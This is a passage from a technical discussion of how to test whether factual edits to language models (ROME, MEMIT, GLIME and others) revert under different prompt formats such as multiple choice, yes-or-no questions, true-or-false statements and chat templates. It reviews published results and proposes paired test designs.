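The opposite case matters when someone makes an edit from a user's question and the model later has to use the fact in a text. Ma and colleagues' fill-in-the-blank prompts for zsRE do this, turning the benchmark's questions into statements. Their results for Llama-2-7B-chat, again without added context, were (in %):

| Editor | Edit prompt, new answer | Paraphrase, new answer | Paraphrase, original answer | Fill-in-the-blank, new answer | Fill-in-the-blank, original answer |
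|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 95.9 | 76.5 | 3.2 | 35.1 | 7.6 |
| MEMIT | 92.5 | 78.5 | 3.7 | 37.5 | 7.6 |
| SERAC | 97.7 | 97.2 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 15.3 |
| IKE | 98.5 | 98.5 | 3.5 | 92.7 | 5.7 |

ROME lost 19 points when the question was reworded as another question, and 61 when it was reworded as a statement with a blank. On CounterFact, where the edit prompt was already a statement, ROME lost only 33 points on the fill-in-the-blank prompts. The change from question to statement probably explains part of the difference. This agrees with the earlier test on GPT-2 XL, where most zsRE edits failed on completion prompts.

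Few of these failures were reversions. At least 57.3% of ROME's answers to the fill-in-the-blank prompts contained neither the new nor the original object. But a reversion rate of 7.6% could be a large share of the reversions that were possible, because the unedited model gave the original answer to only 20.9% of zsRE's edit prompts, compared with 31.8% on CounterFact.

To isolate the effect of a prompt's form, a tester can edit one copy of the model with a statement and another with the matching question, then give both prompts to both copies and to the unedited model. Both prompts should use the same subject name and key words, as in "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is" and "What is Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue?" If each copy gives the new answer only when prompted in the form used for its edit, the editor needs examples of both forms. If both copies fail on the question, the question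 may be harder for the model, and the unedited model's answers will help show whether it is.

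## Asking by multiple choice

A multiple-choice question lists candidate answers, so the model only has to pick one instead of producing the answer itself, as it must for an open question. For the Darrieux edit, the question could be "What was Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue? (A) English (B) Italian (C) French (D) Not sure. Answer with one letter."

The edit made the word "English" more probable after her name, but the correct output is now "A", which the edit did not make more probable. The model has to work out the language, find it in the list and give its letter, and it can fail at either of the last two steps without having reverted to "French". The prompt also contains the word "French", so a model that no longer writes it unprompted may still recognise it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that models fine-tuned on a changed fact gave the new answer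 to open questions but still confirmed the old one when asked if it was correct.

### Choosing and ordering the options

The unrelated option, "Italian", helps to estimate guessing. If a model picks "French" for 30% of facts like this one and the unrelated language for 10%, roughly 10 of the 30 percentage points are probably guesses, assuming that guesses fall equally on both. This only works if the unrelated option is plausible. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, Jung, Son and Lim give the example of an edit about the country where jazz was created, with the options "Indonesia" (new), "United States of America" (original), "uncertain" and "jazz". Few models would take jazz for a country, so almost all guesses would go to the new or the original answer. The "uncertain" option is useful because it means that a model that would decline to answer an open question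 doesn't have to guess.

The question should also make sense without its options, so that the tester can ask it with or without them. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) converts multiple-choice questions into fill-in-the-blank ones only if the answer is a single entity or statement and the wording does not depend on the list of options, as "which of the following" does.

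Models can also have a position bias, a preference for a certain letter or place in the list whatever it contains. Rotating the options exposes it:

| Order | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | Italian | French | Not sure |
| 2 | Italian | French | Not sure | English |
| 3 | French | Not sure | English | Italian |
| 4 | Not sure | English | Italian | French |

Across the four orders, a model that always answers "A" picks each option once, which looks like a reversion rate of 25%. The original answer is at C, B, A and D in turn, so a model that has really reverted gives those letters. The new and original answers are two places apart in the list, so each comes before the other in two of the four orders. If they were adjacent, one would come before the other in three orders, and a model that picks the first plausible language would seem to prefer it.

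Before using the fact in the test, check that the unedited model picks "French" in all four orders of the answer options. If the edited model also picks "French" in all four, the fact has reverted. If it picks "French" in only one or two, the option's position may be the reason.

### Scoring by letter or by the text of the option

The simplest way to score a multiple-choice answer is to read the letter the model writes. Some models write "English" instead of "A", which a tester should accept because the choice is clear. If option A is English, the answer "A. French" contradicts itself and counts as a failure. Searching the output for the original answer, as in an open question, doesn't work well here because the model may repeat the options before choosing, as in "Of English and French, English is correct".

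Another method compares the probabilities of the letters. Reddy and Kuo (2025), in *CaseEdit*, take the model's raw score z for each of five letters and convert the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z_A) + exp(z_B) + exp(z_C) + exp(z_D) + exp(z_E)).

Only the five letters enter the formula, so it always yields a choice, even for a damaged model that would write gibberish.

A tester can also leave out the letters and compare the probabilities of the option texts, which is the same as the pairwise score. *Carpe Diem* (2023) used this method to compare outdated and updated answers after further training. On six test sets, the trained models gave the outdated answer the higher probability in 49.7% to 54.1% of cases, compared with 52.4% to 54.5% before training. *Carpe Diem* concludes that the models failed to learn the updates. But the split was already almost even before training,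 so many of the outdated choices were probably not returns to an answer the model had strongly favored.

### High accuracy with a narrow lead

Reddy and Kuo built CaseEdit from 900 edits about household objects. One changes the use of a butter knife from spreading to tightening screws. Each question offers the new answer, the original one and three unrelated ones, with letters assigned at random. Random assignment spreads any position bias evenly across the benchmark, but testing a fact in only one order can't show whether the model chose its answer because of the position.

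After 50 successive edits to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AlphaEdit scored 93% on direct questions and 91% on reworded ones. MEND, the weakest of the four editors on this model, still scored 86% and 81%. The average probabilities of the new answer look much less secure:

| Editor | Before editing | After 1 edit | After 10 edits | After 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
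| MEMIT | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| ROME | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| MEND | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

With five options, an even split would give each a probability of 0.20. After one AlphaEdit edit, the four options other than the new answer still share 0.63, and the original answer often keeps some of that. Accuracy depends only on which option has the highest probability, so it does not measure how close the original answer is to the top.

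CaseEdit's facts are not ideal for measuring reversion, though. A butter knife can still spread butter after someone has used it on a screw, so the original answer remains true.

### GLIME and a thousand accumulated edits

Jung and colleagues tested the same edits with and without answer options, which allows a closer comparison. They edited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with deliberately false facts from the MQuAKE-Remastered dataset. Each edit used a completion prompt, such as "jazz was created in the country of". After 1,000 successive edits, they tested each model with the original prompt, with a question ("Which country was jazz created in?") and with the original prompt followed by four options. The models answered by greedy decoding in at most 16 tokens.

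Their own editor, GLIME, fine-tunes five layers to minimise

L = L_edit + L_pref + 0.1 · L_replay.

The first term, L_edit = −log p(o′ | q), is small when the new answer o′ is probable after the edit prompt q. The second protects the model's general behaviour. It uses an unrelated user request u with a better reply y⁺ and a worse one y⁻:

L_pref = −log σ(log p(y⁺ | u) − log p(y⁻ | u)),

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The third term repeats L_edit for three earlier edits, so that the model doesn't forget them. GLIME also replaces each gradient G with G(I − BBᵀ), where the columns of B are directions that earlier edits used. This removes the part of the new change that would interfere with them.

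These are the results for five of the seven editors tested:

| Success in free generation (%) | Edit prompt | Reworded question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GLIME | 83.0 | 80.0 | 63.3 |
| Llama, AlphaEdit | 60.4 | 51.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama, WISE | 19.3 | 14.7 | 0.0 |
| Llama, GRACE | 3.5 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| Llama, MEMIT | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen, GLIME | 77.2 | 81.2 | 47.5 |
| Qwen, AlphaEdit | 20.1 | 38.9 | 19.2 |
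| Qwen, WISE | 27.4 | 20.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen, GRACE | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| Qwen, MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The edit prompt and the multiple-choice item start with the same words, so the difference between those two columns comes mainly from the options and the way of answering. On Llama, adding options lowered AlphaEdit's score by 17 points and GLIME's by almost 20, even though random guessing would have scored 25% on the multiple-choice items. On Qwen, GLIME's score fell by about 30 points. Any answer to an open prompt counts as a success if it contains the new object, which is slightly generous. When GPT-4o judged the meaning instead, GLIME's score on Llama's edit prompts fell from 83.0% to 77.5%.

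GRACE and MEMIT had similar accuracy but failed in different ways. GRACE mostly chose the original answer, while the MEMIT model had broken down and, in the printed examples, repeatedly wrote "United", even when asked who founded the Tudor dynasty. GRACE also left Llama's scores on five other benchmarks unchanged, whereas MEMIT reduced its reading comprehension score from 0.503 to zero.

One edit changed the film director Frank R. Strayer from American to Canadian. The GRACE model's answer to the open question was that it had no information about him. If this was typical, many of GRACE's reversions appeared only when the original answer was listed as an option. AlphaEdit gave a similar refusal in this example, but it still chose the original answer for a substantial share of facts across the multiple-choice test. That share was at most 56.6% on Llama, where 43.4% of its choices were correct.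 GLIME chose the original answer much less often, in at most 36.7% of cases.

### Telling reversion from damage

After 1,000 edits, a wrong choice may also come from damage to the model, though AlphaEdit's model was still far from collapse at that point. Its scores had fallen only from 0.802 to 0.772 on ARC, a set of school science questions, and from 0.532 to 0.481 on following instructions. In a longer test on zsRE, its results dropped sharply after about 3,000 edits.

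Forgetting the earliest edits doesn't explain AlphaEdit's multiple-choice errors well. On edit prompts, AlphaEdit did much better on the latest 200 edits than on the first 200, but its multiple-choice accuracy was around 40% for both old and recent edits. That would fit either reversion or a general loss of skill at multiple choice, which would affect all facts equally.

A low multiple-choice score can be misleading. When Jung and colleagues removed the preference term from GLIME, the model still gave the new answer to 82.6% of edit prompts, but its multiple-choice accuracy fell from 63.3% to 1.4%. The model might have chosen the original answer almost every time, but it seems more likely that it didn't answer with a letter. Accuracy rose to 31.3% when they also removed the replay term. Replay repeatedly trains the model to follow an edit prompt with the bare answer, and the multiple-choice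 item begins with that prompt, so the model may have written "Indonesia" where the scoring expected "(A)".

Multiple-choice scores also varied more than the others. A different random seed changed GLIME's accuracy from 63.3% to 57.9%, and replaying five earlier edits instead of three lowered it to 51.8%. In both cases, success on the edit prompts barely changed. A five-point gap between two editors on such a test therefore means little without repeated runs.

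Even if the edited model still works normally, some of its choices of the original answer may not be reversions. Before editing, Llama's teacher-forcing score for the original answers was 64.6% on the edit prompts and 41.8% on the questions, so it probably hadn't learned many of the facts.

A tester can separate these causes by making each edit on a fresh copy of the model, asking the multiple-choice question, and asking it again after all the edits have accumulated. If the model gets a fact wrong only the second time, that suggests interference or damage. Single edits can do harm too. In *Beyond Memorization*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) edited medical exam facts one at a time and then asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct other exam questions that it had always answered correctly. On one of their two datasets, its accuracy on those questions fell from 100% to between 50.0% and 78.3%, depending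 on the editor. Every test therefore needs unrelated multiple-choice questions that the unedited model got right. If the edited model often fails those, its errors on the edited facts are weak evidence of reversion.

### Single edits with and without options

Multiple-choice options don't always make an edit look worse. *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (Cao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests edits in several formats, following HalluEditBench, which also includes multiple-choice questions. The researchers made one edit at a time, each reversing an American public figure's recorded position on a political issue. They kept only positions that the unedited models had correctly picked from a list of labels. One test asked for a letter alone, with "support", "oppose" and "neutral" as options. Another asked the model to analyse the evidence briefly before choosing.

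| Success (%) | Letter only | After analysing the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ROME | 94.5 | 33.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, FT-M | 81.7 | 9.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 60.6 | 1.0 |
| Mistral-7B, ROME | 86.0 | 46.4 |
| Mistral-7B, FT-M | 68.2 | 20.9 |
| Mistral-7B, LoRA | 45.2 | 23.7 |

At most 5.5% of ROME's edits could have reverted when Llama answered with only a letter. Multiple choice therefore does not necessarily undo an edit, which makes it more likely that accumulated damage contributed to the losses in the GLIME study. The two studies also differed in the facts they used, the form of the edits and the number of options.

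The second column counts an answer only if both the letter and the analysis support the new position. Some of the drop comes from this stricter rule rather than reversion. But the analysis also requires the model to recall speeches and votes that the edit never changed, and these support the original answer. In one reply to an open question, a ROME-edited Mistral model stated the new position on gun ownership, called it misleading, and then described a bill to ban assault weapons that the politician had supported.

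On Llama, the editing methods ROME and LoRA scored almost the same on open questions but were 34 points apart when the model answered multiple-choice questions by letter. A judge scored the open answers from 0 to 2, giving 1 for the new position without consistent evidence and 2 for the new position with it. ROME averaged 0.99 and LoRA 1.00.

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Event-level Knowledge Editing*, gave models news of invented events and asked about the likely consequences, both with three options and as open questions. GPT-J, fine-tuned on the events, scored 41.3% with options and 4.8% without. The instruction-tuned model TULU 2 scored 53.9% and 36.3%. The open answers counted only if GPT-4 gave them full marks, so the two scores aren't on the same scale. Guessing matters as well. If a model guesses evenly among k options whenever it doesn't know the answer, its accuracy a corresponds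 to a true rate of

(a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

With three options, correcting for guessing reduces GPT-J's score from 41.3% to about 12% and TULU 2's from 53.9% to about 31%, which is below TULU 2's score on open questions.

A model that passes both formats may still retain the original answer. Slocum and colleagues instructed an unedited model to pretend that a false claim was true. It did well on open questions and on a choice between the true and false versions, but poorly once they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. For an edit meant to remove a fact, a tester should therefore ask for the letter twice, once directly and once after a few sentences of reasoning, and check the reasoning for the original answer.

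## Asking for yes or no, true or false

A yes-or-no question tests only one answer. After an edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, the question might be "Is English Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue?" A "yes" suggests that the edit held, but the model might also answer "yes" for French. A "no" could mean that the model has reverted to French, or that it would answer "no" for French too. Each fact therefore needs two questions, one naming the new answer and one naming the original.

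### The four pairs of answers

| "Is English her mother tongue?" | "Is French her mother tongue?" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The edit held |
| No | Yes | The model reverted |
| Yes | Yes | Yes to both |
| No | No | No to both |

The tester should ask each question in a fresh conversation, since a model that has just said yes to English may say no to French only because that is consistent with its first answer. The tester should also put both questions to the unedited model, which should say no to English and yes to French. If it says yes to both, two yes answers after the edit are not evidence that the edit failed.

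Each question should have only one right answer. Some people have two mother tongues, so "Is French her only mother tongue?" is safer than "Is French her mother tongue?" Tense matters for facts that change over time. After an edit that replaces Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, the right answer to "Is he the chief scientist?" is no, but the right answer to "Was he the chief scientist?" is still yes.

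Fine-tuning can make a model say yes to both the old answer and the new one, as it did in the models of Davidson and colleagues that kept confirming an old answer. The researchers trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 150 invented facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures an imaginary disease. They then trained the models further on the same sentences with the answers replaced. Accuracy on control questions, such as whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, barely changed, so the models hadn't simply begun to say yes to everything. Davidson and colleagues point out that the new training sentences didn't include any statement that the old answer was wrong. Most edits also leave this out, giving Darrieux's mother tongue as English, for example, without adding that it isn't French.

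A model that says "yes" to both the new answer and the original misleads anyone who asks it to confirm the original. The tester can report two reversion rates, as with open answers that name both languages. One counts only the cases where the model says "no" to the new answer and "yes" to the original, and the other counts every "yes" to the original.

The first rate requires counting the pairs fact by fact. In an example from Davidson and colleagues about basketball scores from around 2013, GPT-5.4 accepted the right score in 80% of cases and rejected a wrong one in 88%. They calculate from this that the model would accept only the right score 70% of the time, only the wrong one 2.4%, both 10% and neither 17.6%. These figures come from multiplying probabilities (for example, 0.80 × 0.88 = 0.704), so they are correct only if the two answers are independent.

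For an edited fact, the two answers probably depend on each other, because a failed edit makes both "no" to English and "yes" to French more likely. Let a be the share of facts for which the model says yes to the new answer, and b the share for which it says no to the original. The reversion rate r can then lie anywhere in the range

max(0, 1 − a − b) ≤ r ≤ min(1 − a, 1 − b).

With a = 0.80 and b = 0.88, it could be anything from 0% to 12%.

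### How a habit of saying yes or no distorts the result

Some models lean towards one reply whatever the question. Suppose an edit has held for 60 of 100 facts and reverted for the other 40. The table compares a model without such a habit with two that give a fixed reply to a random fifth of all questions:

| Number of facts | No habit | Habit of "no" | Habit of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to the new answer | 60 | 48 | 68 |
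| Yes to the original answer | 40 | 32 | 52 |
| Pair: edit held | 60 | 48 | 48 |
| Pair: reverted | 40 | 32 | 32 |
| Pair: yes to both | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Pair: no to both | 0 | 20 | 0 |

If the model tends to answer "yes", a tester who asks only about the new answer will record eight false passes, and one who asks only about the original will record 12 false reversions. If it tends to answer "no", the first tester will mistake 12 successful edits for failures, and the second will miss eight reversions. When a tester asks about both answers and pairs the results, all 20 distorted facts show up as "yes to both" or "no to both", and the ratio of held to reverted facts stays at 3 to 2.

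Davidson and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. A model that always says yes scores 50%. In the example above, it is 60% without a habit and 58% with either one, so the habits barely affect balanced accuracy. But it doesn't show how many of the failures are reversions.

The size of such a habit depends on the model, the language and the wording. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts. The models either chose between two labels, such as "valid" and "void" (the neutral version), or said whether the first label was right (the yes-or-no version). On 3,394 English questions, the share of answers against the first label rose from 14% in the neutral version to 41% in the yes-or-no version for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 37% to 63% for GPT-4o.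 It also rose for the other three models. The German and Polish results showed no consistent pattern.

The models in Braun's study seem to have leaned towards rejecting whatever statement the question contained, even when that required a "yes". The counts fit this explanation better than Braun's conclusion that the models favour the word "no" regardless of its meaning. Braun's evidence is that "no" was also common in reply to questions such as "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In reply to that question, "no" means that the clause is valid, which corresponds to the first label in the neutral version. Llama-3.1-8B picked that label 2,915 times but said "no" only 1,390 times when asked if it disagreed. The other four models also said "no" less often than their neutral choices implied.

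A model with this tendency would answer "no" about an edited fact whether the question named English or French. The tendency may well be stronger or weaker for edited facts, since Braun's models judged texts in the prompt instead of recalling facts. Testers therefore need to measure it on the model and questions they are using.

One way is to add a third question that names an unrelated answer, such as "Is Italian her mother tongue?" If the model says yes to the original answer for a share y of the facts and to the unrelated one for a share g, the share of facts for which it really accepts the original is roughly

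(y − g) / (1 − g).

With 28% for French and 10% for Italian, this gives 20%. As in multiple choice, the unrelated answer has to be plausible. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models whether a song had held a certain rank in the American music charts in a given week. The models were more likely to accept a song if it had held that rank the week before or after than if it was picked at random from the top ten.

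Davidson and colleagues also ask both whether an answer is correct and whether it is incorrect. A model biased toward the word "yes" will contradict itself by answering yes to both questions. This check doesn't reveal whether a model tends to reject statements, because such a model will consistently call the answer incorrect. The tester can detect that tendency only by also asking about the other answer.

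Settings, including the amount of reasoning, should stay the same before and after the edit. More reasoning made GPT-5.4 models more likely to accept both right and wrong statements, but reduced Gemini 3 models' tendency to accept statements. Small models may also guess instead of declining to answer. GPT-5.4 Nano declined most open questions about facts with little web coverage, but didn't decline when asked to check an answer to them. Allowing "not sure" as a reply may help here too.

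### HalluEditBench by question type

Huang and colleagues include both questions of the pair in HalluEditBench but score them separately. They edited about 2,000 errors in each of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with seven editors: FT-L, FT-M, LoRA, ROME, MEMIT, GRACE and ICE, a simple form of IKE that states the new fact in the prompt without worked examples. They set the temperature to 0, which amounts to greedy decoding.

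GPT-4o wrote the test questions, and the researchers checked them by hand. These are the questions for one of Llama-3-8B's errors:

| Type | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Edited question | What is the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago? | El Cerro del Aripo |
| Rephrased | What is the name of the highest peak in Trinidad and Tobago? | El Cerro del Aripo |
| Yes | Is El Cerro del Aripo the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago? | Yes |
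| No | Is Pierrepont Hill the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago? | No |
| Multiple choice | The edited question with four mountains as options | The letter for El Cerro del Aripo |
| Reversed | Which country has El Cerro del Aripo as its highest point? | Trinidad and Tobago |

The "no" question should name the model's own earlier answer, but the name doesn't always match exactly. Llama-3-8B had answered "Pierreport Hill", which became "Pierrepont Hill" in the question. The same model had answered only "Vincenzo" when asked who founded Fiat, so the question is "Was Fiat founded by Vincenzo?" A model could easily answer "no" because the surname is missing, regardless of who it now names as the founder.

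Before editing, every model scored above zero on all five types of test question, even though it had answered the edited questions incorrectly. Some of these right answers were probably guesses, since random replies would score about 50% on the "yes" and "no" questions and 25% on multiple choice. If a model already rejected Pierrepont Hill before editing, it had no original answer to revert to on that question.

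Editing helped much less with these questions than with the edited ones. Only ICE raised the average across the five question types more than marginally. FT-L and LoRA lowered the scores on some types, and GRACE lowered them on all five, even though it had the highest overall score on the edited questions.

Reversion alone can't explain GRACE's losses. If the edited model had reverted, it would have repeated its old answers at temperature 0 and scored the same as before. A lower score means the edit turned some right answers into wrong ones. GRACE may have retrieved the stored answer for questions that needed a different kind of reply. For example, a model that answers a yes-or-no question with "El Cerro del Aripo" has used the edit but still gets the question wrong.

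Huang and colleagues score the "yes" and "no" questions separately, so a reversion rate can't be calculated from their results. If an editor scored 70% on both, the model could have reverted on anywhere from none to 30% of the facts. Pairing the recorded answers by fact would give the rate without querying the model again. The reversed questions belong in a separate test, since editors such as ROME don't change a fact in both directions.

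Huang and colleagues also tested how well the edits withstand pressure from a user. They told the edited model that its answer was wrong, asked whether the edited answer was correct, and repeated this for up to ten turns. On Llama-2-7B, the share of "yes" replies fell sharply with every editor. On the other two models, it stayed high and almost constant with ROME and MEMIT, while ICE and GRACE did poorly. A "no" could mean that the model reverted to the original fact or that it deferred to the user, and a model that always says yes would look perfectly robust. Asking about the original answer in the same conversation would help distinguish these cases.

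### A true-or-false test of the new statement

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu and colleagues asked edited models to judge the new fact as a statement. They made 2,000 edits in batches of 100, with nine editors that change the model's weights. They first checked whether the model gave exactly the new answer to the edit prompt. Then they told it to act as a strict fact-checker and to reply with one word, "True" or "False", to a statement such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English." These are the results for three of the editors on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

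| Success (%) | CounterFact, new answer | CounterFact, "true" | zsRE, new answer | zsRE, "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MEMIT | 93.4 | 37.3 | 96.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen, AlphaEdit | 86.0 | 31.2 | 82.4 | 47.3 |
| Qwen, EMMET | 87.5 | 27.0 | 84.4 | 45.6 |
| Llama, MEMIT | 98.2 | 64.6 | 95.4 | 64.4 |
| Llama, AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 76.5 | 94.2 | 70.9 |
| Llama, EMMET | 97.0 | 46.1 | 95.4 | 64.6 |

Liu and colleagues consider the two tasks about equally difficult. They argue that the drop shows that editors rely on shortcuts, such as a direct link from Darrieux's name to the word "English", instead of changing the knowledge stored in the model. The results show that many edits fail to carry over to a new kind of question, but not that the models reverted.

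After MEMIT edits, Qwen failed to call 62.7% of the scored CounterFact statements true. It may have reverted to the original answer for some of these, and for others it may have rejected both answers or replied with something other than "true" or "false". To separate these cases, a tester has to present the original statement as well, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is French", and give both statements to the unedited model. Without the original statement, 62.7% is only an upper limit on reversion among the scored items.

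The gap between the two models suggests that a model's general tendency to answer "true" or "false" also affects the results. After the same 2,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT, the models were only five points apart on the edit prompts but 27 points apart on the true-or-false test. Qwen's edits may have been weaker in a way the edit prompts don't reveal, or Qwen may be more likely to call short statements false. Damage from the accumulated edits is another possible cause. Testing each model on unrelated true and false statements before and after editing would help distinguish these explanations.

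The scoring rule also lowers the results somewhat. Liu and colleagues leave out statements that the model called true both before and after the edit, since those answers can't be credited to the edit. But they count statements that the model called true before and false afterwards as failures. Suppose an unedited model calls 30 of 100 new statements true and 70 false. After the edits, it calls 24 of the 30 and 35 of the 70 true. The rule drops the 24, so the score is 35 out of 76, or 46%. Counting only the 70 statements that the model called false before the edits gives 50%.

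The effect is larger for datasets whose new statements are often true. For example, MQuAKE, another dataset in the study, includes the statement that Kanye West has a child named North West, which an unedited model may well identify as true.

The MQuAKE results also include a likely false pass. After editing with EMMET, Qwen gave the new answer to only 38.2% of the edit prompts but answered "true" to 74.1% of the scored statements. With the other eight editors, it answered "true" to only 12% to 17%. The EMMET edits probably made the model more inclined to answer "true", rather than installing facts that it could confirm but not state. If so, it would have answered "true" to many of the original statements as well.

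Liu and colleagues' negation test gives stronger support for the shortcut explanation. Llama edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 98.2% of the CounterFact prompts and still gave it to 69.4% of the negated ones. On zsRE, the figures were 95.5% and 87.0%. On WikiCounterfact, a fourth dataset, the share fell from 77.5% to 6.2%, so edited models don't always ignore the "not". Tests should also give the negated prompts to an unedited model, because it may continue "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is not" with "French".

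The same shortcut can affect yes-or-no questions. If an edited model replies "English" to "Is French Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue?", the tester should record the reply as unusable in this format, because counting it as a "no" would score a possible shortcut as a successful edit.

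## Testing through a chat template

Chat software almost always wraps each message to an instruction-tuned model (one trained to follow requests) in a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that marks where the message starts and ends and who wrote it. Researchers often edit and test these models without the template, so an edit can pass every test on plain text and still revert when people chat with the model.

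### What the model receives

The table compares the Darrieux edit prompt, sent as a bare string, with an ordinary question sent through the template of Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Part of the input | Bare string | Through the template |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A start-of-text marker | A start-of-text marker |
| Before the request | Nothing | A marker that opens a role label, the word "user", a marker that closes the label, line breaks |
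| Request | The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is | What was Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue? |
| After the request | Nothing | An end-of-turn marker, then a second role label with the word "assistant", line breaks |
| Where the answer starts | Right after "is" | On a new line, in a new turn |

Other models use different templates. Mistral-7B-Instruct's has no role names, only one marker before the user's text and one after it. A template can also start with a system message, with general instructions such as "You are a helpful assistant." Some templates, including Qwen2.5's, insert a default system message if the tester doesn't supply one, so it's worth printing the full token sequence before a test. This also reveals a common mistake, where the template and the tokenizer each add a start-of-text marker.

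### Which differences can disturb an edit

The role markers come before the subject's name, so they can change the key that a model edited with ROME or MEMIT uses to look up the new answer. MEMIT averages the key over short lead-ins, but according to *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, the lead-ins start with common words such as "The", "Because" and "You", so the average doesn't cover role markers. A system message adds more text before the name and may shift the key further. A tester with access to the weights can check this by computing β, the fraction of the edit that takes effect, for the templated prompt. If β is close to 1 and the model still reverts, the cause lies after the lookup.

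Turning the statement into a question mostly affects that later stage, since the words after the name can't change the key. The new turn also affects it, because ROME optimizes its stored value to make "English" probable right after "is", whereas a templated answer starts after a role label and line breaks. A chat model often writes an opening such as "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was" before it names a language. This might help the edit, because that opening is close to the edit prompt. A longer opening about her birth in Bordeaux and her career in French cinema could instead make the model answer "French".

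A chat template can change which token is tested by removing the space before the answer. After "is", the expected token is usually "English" with a space in front, which many tokenizers treat as a different token from "English" at the start of a line. The widely used testing program lm-evaluation-harness drops this space when it applies a template, according to its *Chat Templates* documentation. An edit that raised the probability of one token may have raised the other's less. This affects one-word answers and first-token scores more than full sentences.

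Editors with a separate memory have to match the wrapped question to the edited fact. GRACE seems fragile here, since its score fell sharply in Yang and colleagues' test when they put a short instruction before the question. With IKE, the tester has to record whether the editing prompt goes in the system message or the user's turn.

### Editing and testing with and without the template

To isolate the effect of the template, a tester makes each edit twice, on two fresh copies of the model, once from the bare prompt and once from the templated one. Both copies then answer the same question with and without the template. An invented set of reversion rates shows how to read the results:

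| Reversion rate | Tested without template | Tested with template |
|---|---|---|
| Edited without template | 2% | 14% |
| Edited with template | 10% | 4% |

Reversion averages 3% when the edit is computed and tested in the same format and 12% when the formats differ, so the mismatch adds nine percentage points. Reversion averages 9% when testing through the template and 6% without it, so the template adds only three. The remedy here is to compute the edit in the format users will see, or in both formats if the model also has to complete plain text. If reversion had been 14% in both templated tests, matching the formats would not help, and the editor would need more varied prompts or a different method.

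The comparison should include only facts for which the unedited model gives the original answer both with and without the chat template. A chat model may answer "French" when asked through its template but continue the bare string with something else. Reversion would then seem more common with the template only because the original answer was easier to elicit that way.

The wording must also stay the same in all four cells, because comparing the bare statement with the templated question changes both the wording and the format. The question "What was Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue?" works in both formats. If the cut-off statement is sent as a user's message, the model may comment on it instead of completing it, but the tester can place it at the start of the assistant's turn and let the model continue. Once the four cells are complete, the tester can add a system message to see whether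 it changes the result.

### Fine-tuning through the template

The largest published effect of a template comes from Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025), in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, who studied unstructured edits, where the new knowledge is a passage of text instead of a triple. They edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 975 passages based on CounterFact, one at a time, using plain fine-tuning and AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA. They scored the outputs with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of two texts consists of the same words in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 100:

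| ROUGE-L | Edited question | Paraphrase | Unrelated questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaLoRA, no template | 95.07 | 33.14 | 40.80 | 56.34 |
| AdaLoRA, template | 100.00 | 75.18 | 36.62 | 70.60 |
| Plain fine-tuning, no template | 42.01 | 38.22 | 49.44 | 43.22 |
| Plain fine-tuning, template | 99.99 | 65.51 | 48.52 | 71.34 |

For unrelated questions, the score compares the output with what the model wrote before the edit.

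The rise from 43.22 to 71.34 for plain fine-tuning is probably the result of a copying error. The paper gives eight scores for plain fine-tuning without the template, four of them in the table above. All eight match, to two decimal places, its scores for AlphaEdit on a different model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) and dataset. The template's true effect on plain fine-tuning is therefore unknown.

The AdaLoRA results have no such problem. AdaLoRA's average score rose by about 14 points, and nearly all of the gain came from paraphrases, where the score more than doubled. Scores on the edited question rose by only five points because they were already high, and scores on unrelated questions fell slightly. A tester who checked only the edited question would have concluded that the template hardly mattered.

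Xiong and colleagues say that they varied the template during editing but don't say whether the test prompts had it, so it is unclear which cells of the two-by-two design these rows fill. If every test used the template, the study compares a mismatched cell with a matched one, and the gain may come from matching the formats, which is close to the researchers' explanation. If the test format followed the edit format, the study compares the two matched cells, and the model may simply learn better through its template. Either way, the study covers at most two of the four cells. The researchers also used experiments that all had the template to choose which layers and weights to train, which may have disadvantaged the versions without it.

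ROUGE-L can't measure reversion, because a 20-word answer that matched the target text except for "French" in place of "English" would still score 95.

### Separating the template from added context

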